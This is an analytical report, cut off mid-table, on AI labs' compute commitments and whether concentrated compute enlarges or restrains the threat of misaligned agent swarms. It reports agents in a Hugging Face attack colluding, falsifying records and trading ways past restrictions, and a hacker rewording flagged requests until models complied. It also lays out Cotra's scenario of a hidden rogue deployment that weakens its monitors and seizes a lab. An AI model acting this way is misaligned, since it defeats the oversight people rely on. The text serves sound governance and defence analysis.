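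Forlini's total is $542 to $567 billion and Mowshowitz's is roughly $800 billion because they added up different things. Forlini's includes $125 to $150 billion of TPU compute that Anthropic expects to use from 2028 to 2031. Global Data Center Hub points out that Anthropic left this estimate out of its own table of commitments. Anthropic also left the overall total blank at first, and the categories it reported overlap, so adding them risked double counting.

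Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations total $900.9 billion, mostly for compute and the infrastructure around it. This is the most recent figure, from an amendment of 10 November summarised in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of the total in the twelve months from October 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

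Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion for cloud services, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, which comes to $276.2 billion. It owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the suppliers deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). If a data centre is late, the payments for it are delayed too.

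At the prices Anthropic agreed to in two deals, $900.9 billion would buy about 9 GW. Anthropic agreed to pay $45 billion for 460 MW at a campus in West Virginia, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal*. Less than a week later it committed $35 billion for about 350 MW in Texas, a deal covered in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude*. Both deals work out at about $100 million per megawatt over the life of the contract.

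The annual figures support the same conclusion. $451.6 billion spread evenly through the end of 2030 is about $106 billion a year, enough to rent 7 to 11 GW at Patel's usual prices. Some of Anthropic's leases may cover buildings without chips, in which case the same money would rent more capacity.

Peterson (2026), of 22V Research, another firm that sells research to investors, gives a far higher estimate. He adds up Anthropic's announced deals, from chips to power, and expects the company to grow from 2 GW at the start of 2026 to over 30 GW by the end of the decade. Announcements often give the largest size a deal could reach, while the filing gives the minimum that Anthropic must pay. If both figures are roughly right, Anthropic has committed to about a third of the capacity it has lined up.

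### From a signed lease to a running chip

Much of the confusion about the pipeline comes from mixing capacity at different stages, when only *running* capacity can host an agent. A company may have *signed* for a site that has no construction loan yet. A *financed* site has the money, or someone to guarantee it, but may lack permits, power or workers. A site *under construction* may have no chips on order.

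OpenAI's Ohio campus, none of which is running yet, shows how much capacity can differ between these stages. OpenAI has an agreement for up to roughly 8 GW and expects the first 800 MW by 2028, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Nvidia is backing the project with as much as $105 billion, but that its guarantee covers only an initial phase of 4.25 GW.

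Sources differ on the size of the campus. The larger figures are about a fifth higher than the smaller ones, so they probably include cooling and other overhead. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* gives 10 GW for the site and 5 GW for the part that Nvidia backs.

Anthropic commits to data center buildings first and to chips later. Its strategy, according to the prospectus quoted by Global Data Center Hub, is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". Some of its power and building contracts run for 20 years, while its leases on chips from Broadcom run for five. It typically arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available.

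That lead time makes the forecasts for 2027 firmer than those for 2028. Anthropic should by now have contracts for most of the compute it will use in late 2027, but it has yet to arrange much of what it would need a year later.

### What could break the trend

Some possible obstacles would reduce the total compute built, and others would reduce the two labs' share of it. A general chip shortage could even raise their share, because the available chips would go to the highest bidders.

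Chips are already in short supply. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that supply can meet only about 70% of demand, according to 鲍 and 张. Making more takes years because every supplier has to expand. The most advanced chips need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and those machines need mirrors from Carl Zeiss. Patel expects ASML to make about 100 of the machines in 2030.

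Dwarkesh found this hard to believe. He estimated that $6 billion invested in chip factories produces a gigawatt of chips every year, and that each gigawatt can earn around $100 billion annually. He argued that with returns like that, somebody would pay for more mirrors. Patel agreed that suppliers would eventually respond but doubted they would before 2029, because orders take a long time to reach the companies at the far end of the supply chain.

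Construction could delay new capacity even where chips are available. Broadcom is making OpenAI's first custom chip and plans to deploy 1.3 GW of it in Broadcom's 2027 financial year, but it has said the timing will depend on land, power and buildings. The labs' contracts are concentrated in a few very large, new campuses, so delays could hurt them more than they would hurt a hyperscaler with hundreds of existing buildings.

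Opposition from neighbours adds to the risk. Patel named New York, Texas and Ohio as states where politicians were restricting data centres or trying to. OpenAI has offered concessions to residents near its Georgia site. In November it also promised to pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at future American campuses it owns and operates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses*. Such promises help get sites approved but raise the cost of running them.

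Rising prices affect the labs' share more directly. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% during the year, and thought the two labs were the most likely cause. Patel doubts that the labs could get 70% of the world's compute in 2028 at anything like current prices. They might have to pay $25 to $50 million per megawatt, which would use up most or all of what Anthropic now earns from its best-performing capacity. To keep going, they would need to earn more per megawatt, and Patel thinks $70 or $80 million by the end of 2027 is possible. He also expects chip and memory makers to raise their prices and take part of that gain.

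The owners may refuse to sell. Google, Amazon and Meta have their own AI labs, and Patel questions whether they would sell so much of their compute. He says Meta and SpaceX are hoarding it by building data centres without a customer, then deciding whether to use the chips or rent them out at a high price. So far the labs have usually found a seller. Microsoft signed a letter of intent for the West Virginia campus in March 2026 but abandoned the deal over the summer, and Anthropic then took the space. Both labs are also trying to depend less on the hyperscalers, OpenAI by designing chips and Anthropic by leasing its own.

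SemiAnalysis estimates that the industry will spend about $11 trillion on AI infrastructure from 2024 to 2029 and borrow about $5 trillion of it. The companies that rent computing capacity to the labs already spend more than they earn. 鲍 and 张 report negative free cash flow of $23.7 billion at Oracle and, in a single quarter, $5.7 billion at CoreWeave. These companies can borrow because the labs have promised to rent from them for years, so a loss of confidence in either lab would stop construction by companies that seem unrelated to it.

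Anthropic looks able to meet its compute commitments for the next year or so. By Mowshowitz's account, it had $131 billion on hand, nearly twice what it owes over the twelve months from October. After that, its ability to pay depends on growth. Its customers have made no comparable commitments and can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a pessimistic case, near the 10th percentile of its growth expectations.

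Revenue has so far grown fast enough to keep lenders willing to lend. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, estimates that the two labs' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. It nearly doubled in the first three months of the year, then took about four months to double again. The slower doubling may be the start of a slowdown or just noise in the reports.

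Some of Anthropic's financing would shrink if its growth slowed. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. The Broadcom notes let Anthropic add interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash, which reduces its payments now but increases the amount it must repay later.

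Finally, governments or the labs may hold back new models. A lab earns far more per megawatt than its rivals only while it sells better models than they do. Patel argues that safety rules slow the American labs more than the Chinese companies that release open-weight models, so rivals catch up with what the labs are allowed to sell. He pointed out in August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks and was not releasing its new model, Astra. OpenAI has since released Astra, and Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. But a longer delay at all the leading American labs would reduce the income they use to outbid everyone else.

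## The case that concentrated compute enlarges the threat

The best-known call for the labs to slow down came from Amodei, who heads one of them. He made it on 12 September 2026, in the essay that contains the botnet warning, and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building the next models. The second was the attack on Hugging Face.

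### Amodei's warning and his plan

Amodei describes the agents in that attack as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed their own results for the group's. They did little damage, but he worries about a later swarm that is just as misaligned and more capable. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expects the possible damage to keep growing after that if models improve without better safeguards.

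He reasons from capability and misalignment, holding misalignment at its July 2026 level while capability rises. He does not treat the number of agents as a separate factor, or mention how much compute OpenAI or any other company has in either the warning or the two reasons for slowing down.

His plan for slowing down has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
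2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may improve unchecked. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same a few hours later, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026). Neither promise slowed anyone's training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to take long enough over each model to make it safe, not to stop training. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

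The phrase "pace the frontier" had already appeared in an open letter from 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the US government to help develop the means of slowing down, in case the world needs them. Amodei went further and called for a slowdown now.

At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed turning the plan into law, with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and some control over the pace of the whole field. Anthropic has adopted a mild version of the speed limit. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by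 at least six weeks.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic and that outside monitors achieve little unless a government can punish the company they monitor. Amodei's November proposals partly address the enforcement problem. The concern about Anthropic's motive is fair, but it isn't evidence about whether a more capable swarm could build the botnet.

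None of the three steps would spread compute among more companies. In November Amodei included keeping American export controls on China in the third step, which would help keep most of the chips where they are now. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, highlights Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. By that argument, a large American lead in compute gives the labs room to be careful. Bauschard sees a contradiction, because Amodei warns that AI systems may escape human control but assumes, when discussing China, that they will obey whoever owns them.

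### Four premises about compute

The argument that concentrated compute makes the threat larger therefore has to go beyond Amodei's warning. His January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, supplies much of what it needs. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. The chips that train a model can later run a very large number of copies of it.
2. The copies share the model's faults, so many of them can go wrong together.
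3. A company's own systems give its agents access, speed and a place to coordinate.
4. No other actor can run comparable numbers.

If these premises are all true, a lab with more compute has more agents that could fail at the same moment, and nobody outside the industry could match them. The premises are empirical, but some have much better evidence than others.

The many-copies premise is part of Amodei's picture of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He writes that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and that this matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. The copies could work on unrelated tasks or together on one. The millions are a projection, since the system he described didn't yet exist. But OpenAI has since run about 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem, and about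 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. The number in the attack depended on how many agents OpenAI was testing, and its chips could have run far more. The premise would fail if the most capable agents each needed so much compute that even a large lab could run only a few thousand.

Shared faults matter because they change the worst case. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each has a 1% chance of turning against its instructions. If the failures are unrelated, about ten agents will go wrong, and the chance of even thirty doing so is below one in a million. If all 1,000 have the same flaw and the same situation triggers it, there is a 99% chance that none go wrong and a 1% chance that they all do. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but only the shared flaw could realistically produce a swarm of misaligned agents by accident.

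The Hugging Face incident lies somewhere between these extremes. About 1,200 agents used the message board, but roughly 500 of them took no part in the attack, so the copies did not all behave alike. They also came from more than one model. Franzen reports that an internal research model was mainly responsible but that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, was also involved.

Amodei suspects that models from different companies may also share faults, because the whole industry uses similar methods to train and align them. He adds that the cost of training may leave the world with systems that all derive from a few base models. Shared faults increase the overall danger but weaken the case against concentration, which is strongest if each lab's faults are different. If every lab's agents are prone to the same failure, dividing the chips among twenty labs would do little good.

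The premise about a company's own systems is partly true. Agents that a lab launches don't have to steal a model or pay for chips, and in July they communicated through a store of software packages. But they can also communicate elsewhere. According to Franzen, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki, where they traded answers and ways of getting past restrictions. Researchers then found at least ten more sites that OpenAI's agents had used in this way. However, a wiki can't supply accelerators or access to the code and tools a lab uses to build its next model.

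The claim that nobody else has comparable numbers is strongest for criminals. One per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 17,000 H100e, which would cost roughly $300 million a year to rent at $2 an hour each. China is also well behind. In a policy paper, Anthropic says democracies have "a substantial lead in compute". The Decoder reports the paper's projection that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, would reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026. Anthropic wrote the paper to argue for defending that lead, but Epoch AI's ownership data also support the view that China is well behind.

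A few hyperscalers, and perhaps a few states, could run as many agents as an AI lab. At the end of 2025, Google owned almost three times as much compute as OpenAI used. Amodei also worries about governments that host large data centres without building frontier models, because they could seize the machines.

### What a company's share adds

A million H100e can run the same number of agents whether they make up half of the world's compute or a twentieth. Most of the argument so far therefore depends on how much compute a lab has, and would apply equally if everyone else had just as much. Showing that the lab's share also matters requires a further argument.

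The best argument that concentration enlarges the threat is that it would weaken defence. In his January essay, Amodei argues that countermeasures could protect people from a government with powerful AI only if the defenders had AI that was about as capable and as numerous. The same reasoning applies to a swarm of autonomous agents. OpenAI used 11 to 15% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025, so the rest of the world had six to eight times as much, though most of that was choosing posts and ads or serving customers. If one lab reached a quarter of the total, the rest of the world would have only three times as much. The lab's competitors would also have fewer machines to lend to the defence in an emergency.

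This step depends on defenders needing compute in proportion to the number of attackers, which is doubtful. A fix for a software flaw protects every machine that installs it, however many agents are looking for that flaw. But the number of attackers could matter when defenders must search thousands of networks for intruders. Amodei also thinks some technologies may favour the attacker so strongly that well-behaved AIs can't always keep the others in check. If he is right, a small swarm might be enough, and a large compute share would add less to the danger than the argument implies.

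The argument also assumes that extra agents add to what a swarm can do to a network, since otherwise a larger fleet would be no greater threat. Finally, it assumes that the company fails to stop the agents in time. If the company would stop them, the number of agents it *could* run is little guide to the number that would take part in an attack.

### Cotra's warning shot

Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face attack with Wijk and Greenblatt, wrote in late August 2026 that her personal view was that it was a major warning shot and possibly the last one. She said the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the typical case known six months earlier, in which a single agent had edited the tests it had to pass or opened an answer file.

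The scale of the attack and the agents' cooperation surprised her. She found hundreds of agents that divided up long projects, took risks for one another and tried to falsify the records of what they had done. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one had launched several helpers.

Amodei's swarm spreads across the internet, but Cotra expects the more dangerous swarm to stay inside an AI company. It would begin with a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that keeps running there without the company's knowledge. The group could recruit newer, more capable models and weaken the systems that monitor it. As the company handed more of its work to agents, the group might gain control of the company and the development of its next models. By then, governments and armies might depend on those models. Cotra thought agents would probably be able to set up such a deployment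 within six months, by about the end of February 2027. She didn't put a date on the later stages.

Compute matters more in this scenario than in Amodei's. A swarm inside a lab needs no botnet, because the company pays for the chips and keeps buying more. A hidden group is also probably easier to miss when it uses 1% of a very large fleet of chips than when it uses most of a small one. But this problem depends on the size of the fleet, so a lab with the same number of chips would face it even if the rest of the world had many more.

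Cotra's "50%" is a judgement extrapolated from two points. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people, so, as she acknowledges, the incident is weak evidence of how well they would hide if they tried. They may also have cooperated because they were all taking the same kind of test and had the same reasons to cheat. If agents doing ordinary, varied work don't cooperate in this way, the route she describes becomes much less likely.

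### Deliberate use by a company or an insider

The agents discussed so far act against their company's wishes. Amodei's January essay also ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power, and it puts AI companies fourth, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and non-democratic countries with large data centres. He writes that companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do would be illegal or look very suspicious, but that they could still, for example, manipulate their own users. His argument could be extended to a company attacking computer networks.

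It is plausible that concentrated compute enlarges the threat, because agents replace people. A government that wants 10,000 hackers has to recruit them, and any of them can refuse an order or talk to a journalist. A handful of managers could give the same order to 10,000 agents. Amodei makes this point about drone armies, which he fears would have too few "fingers on the button". When a few companies use most of the compute, fewer people can also prevent an attack by refusing to help.

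Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes two ways an AI project could enable a coup. The project's leaders could build systems that are secretly loyal to them, or senior officials could reserve the best capabilities in hacking and other fields for themselves. Agents that secretly served one executive would look misaligned to everyone else in the company, which would make it harder to distinguish accident from intent. Forethought recommends audits for secret loyalties, and recommends that AI projects share their frontier systems with several outside parties so that no small group has sole access.

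Customers would notice if a lab took away the machines that serve them, but they don't see its research compute. Research accounted for about half of OpenAI's total compute in 2025, or some 870,000 H100 equivalents at the end of the year. Amodei suggests that companies publicly promise not to let single individuals use large amounts of compute in unaccountable ways. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) had already recommended tools to detect internal agents that egregiously misuse compute. Such tools might catch an ordinary employee but would offer little protection against the managers who control the tools.

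Nobody ordered the Hugging Face attack, so it is not evidence that any of this will happen. A lab's management also has an obvious reason not to wreck the internet, since the lab needs it to reach customers. Anyone who did decide to misuse a fleet would be more sensible to seek quiet access to a few valuable systems, which would take skill and secrecy, and probably far fewer agents than a large lab can run.

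## The case that concentrated compute restrains agents or matters little

Amodei's critics make three arguments about compute. Some say agents are easier to stop than ordinary malware because they need AI chips. Others think nobody could take over the whole internet, however many chips they had. Others say attackers can already do serious damage with models anyone can download, so the labs' share of compute hardly matters. These arguments partly conflict. For example, if a swarm can do its damage with few chips, it has many places to get them and is harder to cut off.

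### Compute as a leash

Lee, of the SANS Institute, thinks the need for compute is a weakness. A company that sells access to its model can watch for misuse and close an attacker's account, and an attacker who switches to an open-weight model still has to pay for chips. "Either way it's a clear leash we've never had on a botnet," he told Sabin.

Police can disrupt a botnet, but its operators often rebuild it. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) gives the example of Bumblebee, a program that criminals use to install other malware. Police disrupted it in May 2024, and it was back by October. A swarm of AI agents that lost all its chips would stop immediately, and none of the agents could look for replacements.

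Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* describes how a group sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party used Claude for largely autonomous espionage against about 30 American targets. Because the group relied on Claude, Anthropic could cut it off. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026, all of which the company says it disrupted, though it can report only the misuse it notices.

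Uren describes a case in which the monitoring did very little. A young man in Addis Ababa used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies, telling the models he had permission to test their security. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged ten violations in total, and each time he got them to comply by rewording the request. OALABS, a security research group, worked out what he had done from a copy of his files.

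If Lee is right, concentration should help, because there are fewer suppliers to watch. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The other 29% was still about 5.8 million H100e, more than three times what OpenAI used. A regulator could therefore watch most of the world's compute by dealing with five companies, but a swarm of agents would still have plenty of compute to run on elsewhere.

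How well chips are monitored also depends on whether their owner or their user is watching. A cloud company might notice a new customer who suddenly rents 10,000 chips. It would have much more trouble noticing 10,000 chips doing something they shouldn't inside OpenAI's fleet, because only OpenAI knows what they are supposed to be doing. As the labs take a larger share of compute, more of the monitoring falls to them, whether or not they are able to do it.

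Even if providers can cut off an agent's compute, they may be too slow to prevent the first damage. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine they entered to the next. The fastest took 27 seconds. A provider that closes an account after two days acts too late to protect the first victims, but it can end a long campaign. Lee's argument is therefore more convincing for a persistent botnet run by agents than for a single destructive attack. To show that cutting off compute works, he would need evidence that providers notice such a campaign early and that the agents can't move to other chips before the cutoff.

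### Proposals to monitor compute or cut it off

Proposals to regulate AI through its chips predate the fear of swarms of agents. Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies could secure AI systems, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers do and act against those who break the rules. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, from the same period, explains that rented chips are easier to control because the provider can shut off access at any stage and already measures each customer's use for billing.

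Most proposals start with checking who the customer is. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, but AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as not enacted. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* supports such checks with the example of Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. This became known only when Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would apply the checks worldwide and require providers to refuse large amounts of compute to anyone they had not verified.

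Most of the existing rules, however, were designed for training, while agents run on inference. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and an American order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10²⁶. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither rule attaches any duty to inference. A developer could train one model, report it properly and then run ten million agents without crossing another threshold.

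Ansari rates twenty methods of governing inference, from checking account identities to switching off a running system. Big providers already sell the underlying technology for fifteen of them, but that doesn't mean it would withstand an attack. Ansari tests each method against four kinds of adversary at three levels of skill. Switching off a running system is relevant to nine of these twelve combinations, and of those it is adequate in two, partly adequate in five and inadequate in two. No method is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

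Inference is harder to police than training because it consists of a huge number of small requests, many of them from software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that customers can split their use among several providers or countries. It describes a proposal to count each customer's chip-hours and warn when the total nears a limit, without looking at their data. But this works only if the providers share their counts.

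*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) considers two further ways a compute provider could monitor its customers. The provider could scan what customers ask a model to do, which is feasible when it serves the model itself but much harder when the customer rents bare chips. It could also look for unusual bursts of compute use, since searching software for flaws takes a lot of inference, but many honest customers may use just as much. Goemans and colleagues think the signals would work best together, so that suspicious content plus a burst of compute use might justify opening an unverified customer's logs. They consider the legal and commercial obstacles serious and largely unexamined. Many of them work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company runs one of the clouds that would have to do the monitoring.

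UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, during an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills. But the amendment's definition of an emergency covers only AI systems available to many people in the UK or to essential services. Read literally, it would exclude a model that a lab was still testing, as OpenAI was in July.

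The UK government opposes a "kill switch" for dangerous AI. A spokesperson told the BBC that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" because people abroad could still develop or misuse the same models (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). The government has instead proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their models, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed a "power to stop" among the gaps in British regulation.

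The spokesperson's objection is much weaker in the United States, where the largest owners of AI compute are based. CyberScoop's *A builder's view of the AI arms race* reports that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's Mythos model offline over export controls, and that the model came back with new safeguards. So a government can cut customers off from a model. Stopping agents that a lab is running internally would be a different operation, and no government has tried it.

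### What taking over the internet would mean

Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, even for AI agents. The internet is many separate networks running on different technologies, so no single break-in would give access to all of them. Dhamani also asked what "take over" means. It could mean controlling most connected devices, being able to knock most services offline, or infecting so many machines that nobody can clean them all.

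Computer worms have already spread widely without using AI. MalwareTech activated a kill switch that stopped WannaCry from encrypting files, but the worm still spreads today. SQL Slammer, a worm from 2003, doubled the number of machines it had infected every 8.5 seconds and reached nearly every vulnerable one within ten minutes. But each worm relied on a particular flaw, so machines without that flaw were safe from it.

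Agents could look for a different flaw in each network, which would weaken the argument from variety. The cost of doing so is easier to estimate than the likelihood. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview took full control of a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The network was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders. MalwareTech estimates that each attempt cost $2,500 to $12,500, or roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success.

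At that rate a million networks would cost $8 billion to $42 billion, about one to four times what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Defended networks would cost more. But Mythos Preview did better with larger budgets, the labs have released stronger models since April, and a flaw in a common product can be exploited again at almost no cost. Dhamani therefore seems right about the expense for now, but it could fall quickly.

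The same prices also give some support to the case that concentration is dangerous. A thousand networks would cost $8 million to $42 million, which is a lot for most criminals but less than half a per cent of Anthropic's quarterly compute bill.

Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, calls the swarm scenario "far-fetched" and complains that those who put it forward don't have to "show your predicates". That is a fair criticism of Amodei's essay, which doesn't explain which machines the agents would enter, where their models would run or why nobody could remove them. Sabin adds that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were taking a hacking test with their safety classifiers switched off, so their behavior may not reflect how agents act in normal use. The lack of explanation is a reason to distrust a forecast of 6 to 12 months, but it is only weak evidence that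 such a swarm is impossible.

Agents could cause serious harm with far less than a takeover. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could cause "many billions in damage today" and would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers. A supplier's customers trust its updates and often give it access to their own systems, so one break-in can reach thousands of organisations. Jack Nelson, of the software company Ivanti, expects that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions could cause meaningful disruption.

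Uren describes a small example that didn't depend on a swarm. Hackers used an old login to enter Klue, a business intelligence platform, and took the digital keys its customers had used to connect it to other services. At least five security companies then lost data from their Salesforce accounts. Researchers at Calif have used AI to help build a worm that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to each victim's contacts without anyone clicking a link.

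Dhamani and Madduluri can both be right. Sceptics who want to dismiss the danger, and not just the headline, would have to show that defenders could also contain attacks on shared suppliers. To argue that concentrated compute enlarges the threat, one would have to show that these attacks require a large fleet of agents and not just skill.

### Attackers who don't need a lab's compute

Some researchers think the labs' compute share is the wrong thing to measure. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that most of today's AI systems, not just the frontier models, can carry out cyberattacks automatically. Uren agrees about ordinary hacking, and thinks the man in Addis Ababa could now do the same work on his own machine with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model. Uren concludes that governments should focus on securing networks, since they can't keep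 dangerous models away from criminals.

MalwareTech goes further and doubts that most criminals want generative AI at all. They can already buy malware, phishing campaigns and access to company networks as services, usually for less than building the same thing with AI would cost. A language model is also slow compared with an ordinary program such as the WannaCry worm, which could have infected hundreds of machines in the time a chatbot takes to answer "hello".

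Weaker models can partly make up the difference by working longer. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. This helps outsiders, but it also makes compute more valuable, because labs have both the most chips and better models, and can let those models work longer too.

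The case against measuring compute share has two other weaknesses. First, Uren's evidence mostly concerns routine hacking. An evaluation of the open-weight model Kimi 2.5 found it competitive on structured security tasks but worse than the frontier models of its time at finding and exploiting flaws, which an attack on well-defended suppliers may require. Second, the argument concerns outsiders. A misaligned swarm inside a lab already has the lab's model and chips, so free alternatives make no difference to it. The labs' share would be irrelevant only if the damage leveled off at about the number of agents a criminal group can afford.

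### The same compute on defence

Companies with large amounts of compute can use it to find and fix software flaws before attackers find them. A lab that keeps a model closed can also give defenders a head start, which it can't do once anyone can download the model. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it gave a few dozen organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, one of them 27 years old.

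Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, calls the project necessary but expects it to reach only a tiny percentage of the world's vulnerable infrastructure at first. The lab chose the participants, most of which were large companies with their own security teams. OpenAI's Patch the Planet, which began in June with the security firm Trail of Bits, covers open-source software, which many organisations use. Access also depends on where defenders are. According to Smith, the Centre for the Governance of AI found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

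More compute helps mainly with finding flaws, which may not be the hard part. David Lindner, a security chief with 25 years in the industry, makes this objection in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 99% of the previously unknown flaws it had found were still unpatched. A lab can use its chips to write and test a patch, but the owner of each machine has to install it.

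MalwareTech argues that defenders don't need AI, because companies lose to human attackers by leaving passwords to privileged accounts exposed on their networks and taking days to act on an alarm. Using AI to read alarms faster wouldn't help a company that needs 30 minutes to lock a stolen account when the average attacker moves on to other systems in 29. After testing Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute also recommended basics such as regular updates and strict access controls.

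The defensive argument therefore depends on how far fixes spread before attackers get a similar model. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by 6 to 7 months, which gives a rough idea of the time available. Many power plants and water systems can't be updated that fast. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks told Goldstein that such systems often go years without an update, because a change to one part can break the others.

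## How many agents a company's compute can run

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's chips could probably have run between 700,000 and 9 million agents on a frontier model, if the company had used them for nothing else. The range is wide because the number depends on the model, the task and the age of the chips as well as the size of the fleet. The calculation itself is short:

*agents = chips × tokens per second per chip × fraction assigned ÷ tokens per second per agent*

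Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The fraction assigned is the part of the fleet that runs agents.

### From chips to agents

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could generate tokens if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters. With 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request, which is typical of coding agents, the chips would generate 6 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 input tokens, as in a long agent session, they would generate only 500 million a second.

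Those chips come to about 8.6 million H100e, so each H100e generates about 700 tokens a second with the shorter requests and 58 with the longer ones. Epoch AI lowered its theoretical figures to match 111 test runs on real machines.

Frontier models cost more to run than Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 sells for 7.5 times as much per token. Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is profit over running costs, while Kimi sells close to cost, so GPT-5.5 may need about four times as much compute per token. For a fleet of 1.74 million H100e, with each agent writing 35 tokens a second, the formula gives:

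| | Low case: 128,000-token requests | High case: 25,000-token requests |
|---|---|---|
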